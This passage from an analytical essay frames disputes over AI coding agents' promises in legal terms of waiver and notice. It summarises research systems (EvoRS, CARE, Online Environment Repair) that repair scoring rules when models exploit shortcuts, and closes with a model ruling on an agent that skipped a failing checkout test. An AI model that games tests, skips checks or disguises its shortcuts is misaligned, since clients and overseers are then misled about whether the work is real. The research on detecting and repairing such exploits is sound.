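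Judges should exclude conduct flagged as exploitation only if the flag is based on something other than the disputed reading, such as the agent's own note that it was cheating. Otherwise, whoever flags a skipped test is assuming that the promise forbade skipping, which is what the judge has to decide. Excluding flagged conduct can also distort the record. If the wary judge drops two flagged skips and keeps one burdensome repair, that judge's figure for the broad reading rises from 93% to 96%.

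Restarting the record whenever the deployer installs a new policy version prevents an old version's conduct from being used to interpret a new version's promises. But it also discards honest practice that continued after the update. A deployer could release a trivial update after a run of expensive repairs to erase the evidence that it had understood the promise broadly. The client should therefore still be able to use the old record to show what the client had come to expect.

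The last safeguard is to announce a changed reading before anyone scores the agent on it. This is fair to the deployer for the same reason the Code requires notice before a party withdraws a waiver. But it leaves the loophole open until the new reading takes effect and reveals to the deployer which shortcut the judge has noticed.

### Systems that revise the scoring rule

The test for whether an agent kept a promise can change while the interpretation of the promise stays fixed. Several recent training systems, for example, revise their scoring rules when a model finds a shortcut, treating the shortcut as a fault in the scoring.

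In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on writing and roleplay. Every five training steps, a separate AI designer reviewed the scoring system. It read the model's recent responses and their scores, then proposed changes to the criteria, the scoring method or how the system combined several scores. The designer tested each proposal on the same responses and adopted it only if it fixed the scoring fault without spoiling the scores of good responses.

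At step 15, for example, it found that padded text, leftover template phrases and unsupported figures were earning high scores, so it added a penalty for them. At step 60, it rejected a stricter penalty that had begun to affect legitimate technical writing.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's highest-scoring response with a fixed reference answer. If the response meets a criterion only by exploiting it, *CARE* rewrites the criterion or adds a rule that gives such responses a score of zero. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) repairs the tests that score a coding model but leaves the task description unchanged.

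| System | What it updates | Evidence for an update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRS | Criteria, scoring methods and how scores combine | Recent responses and their scores | Shortcuts in 6.5% of writing outputs, compared with 7.7% before training and about 14% after training on fixed criteria |
| CARE | The exploited criterion, or a new rule against the exploit | The top response beside a reference answer | Win rate against reference answers kept improving over 300 steps |
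| Online Environment Repair | Tests and the files around them | What the submitted code did when run | Shortcuts in 0.06% of training attempts, compared with 36.9% without repairs |

The EvoRS roleplay results suggest that even a good scoring rule can become less useful if it stays fixed while the model changes. The model scored 60.9 before training and 65.7 after training with a scoring system that evolved, but only 60.6 when the researchers used the final version of that system from the start. EvoRS had a slight advantage in writing, with 502 wins and 463 losses against the closest competing method.

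Repairing coding tests is the closest parallel to a waiver followed by notice. Lu and colleagues leave the score of the run that revealed a shortcut unchanged and apply the repaired tests only to later runs. They argue that punishing the run would encourage models to disguise their shortcuts. A penalty based on what the code did, rather than on how the model explained it, cut shortcuts to 0.14%, almost as well as repairing the tests did, but it also gave many valid solutions a score of zero. The model trained with this penalty solved 38% of new problems within eight attempts, compared with 47% for the model trained with repaired tests.

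Each repair must pass three checks that a judge could also use. The task must stay the same, the shortcut must now fail, and a correct solution must still pass. The system wrongly flagged valid solutions 448 times, and the checks kept all of these false alarms from changing a test. For the coding agent, an acceptable new test would keep the promise's wording and catch the skipped checkout test, but still allow a skip that the client had requested for a retired feature.

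Shortcuts rose only to 0.21% when the researchers waited 20 training steps after finding a shortcut to repair the tests. This delay did little harm because, without repairs, shortcuts became common only after about 70 steps. When the researchers began repairs on a model that already had the habit, it stopped exploiting the repaired tests within two steps, but it still took shortcuts in 86% of attempts on new problems with unrepaired tests. A client who objects late may therefore stop the skipping it knows about without ending the agent's habit.

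These systems also need a standard of good work from outside the model. To avoid shared blind spots, Wang and colleagues recommend tying the evaluator to outside preferences or strong adversarial testing. CARE uses its reference answers as the standard, Lu and colleagues use the fixed task, and the coding agent's judge uses the first reading.

### A model ruling

Suppose the client in the dispute over the six nightly runs had asked the agent to "get the build green for Sunday's launch". The same policy version ran all week and had the time and access to repair the checkout fault. The engineer had authority to accept the work, and the contract had no clause about tolerance. The client complained on Friday morning, after the fourth run. A judge could rule as follows.

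> The agent promised working code. The client wanted a green build because customers were about to use the program, and they can't buy anything if the checkout page crashes. The judge gave this reading a probability of 80% before reading the logs. That reading remains more likely, at about 59%, even if the judge counts each of the first three nights' skips separately and gives the engineer's silence some weight. Skipping saved the agent work whatever it had promised, and the engineer was too busy with the launch for silence to be strong evidence. Because it is doubtful whether the silence showed what the promise meant, the judge treats it as a waiver of the client's right to complain. The engineer knew why the agent had skipped the test on those three nights and could have objected each morning. The waiver also covers the fourth night, because the deployer had received no warning before that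 run. The client's complaint on Friday withdrew the waiver. The deployer has the rest of the day to change the agent's instructions and has shown no commitment that would make the withdrawal unjust, so the agent must repair the checkout fault in tonight's run and hand over working code on both remaining nights. The parties did not modify the promise, because the client never agreed that skipped tests would count as passing from then on. The scores for the first four nights stand. From tonight, the scoring program will treat any test that the agent switches off as a failure, unless the client asked for the skip, and the deployer must receive this rule before the run begins. No later judge may use these four nights as evidence that "passing" includes skipping. In a new dispute over the same words and the same kind of request, the judge should start again at 80%, unless the client has since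 accepted skipped tests knowing why the agent skips them.
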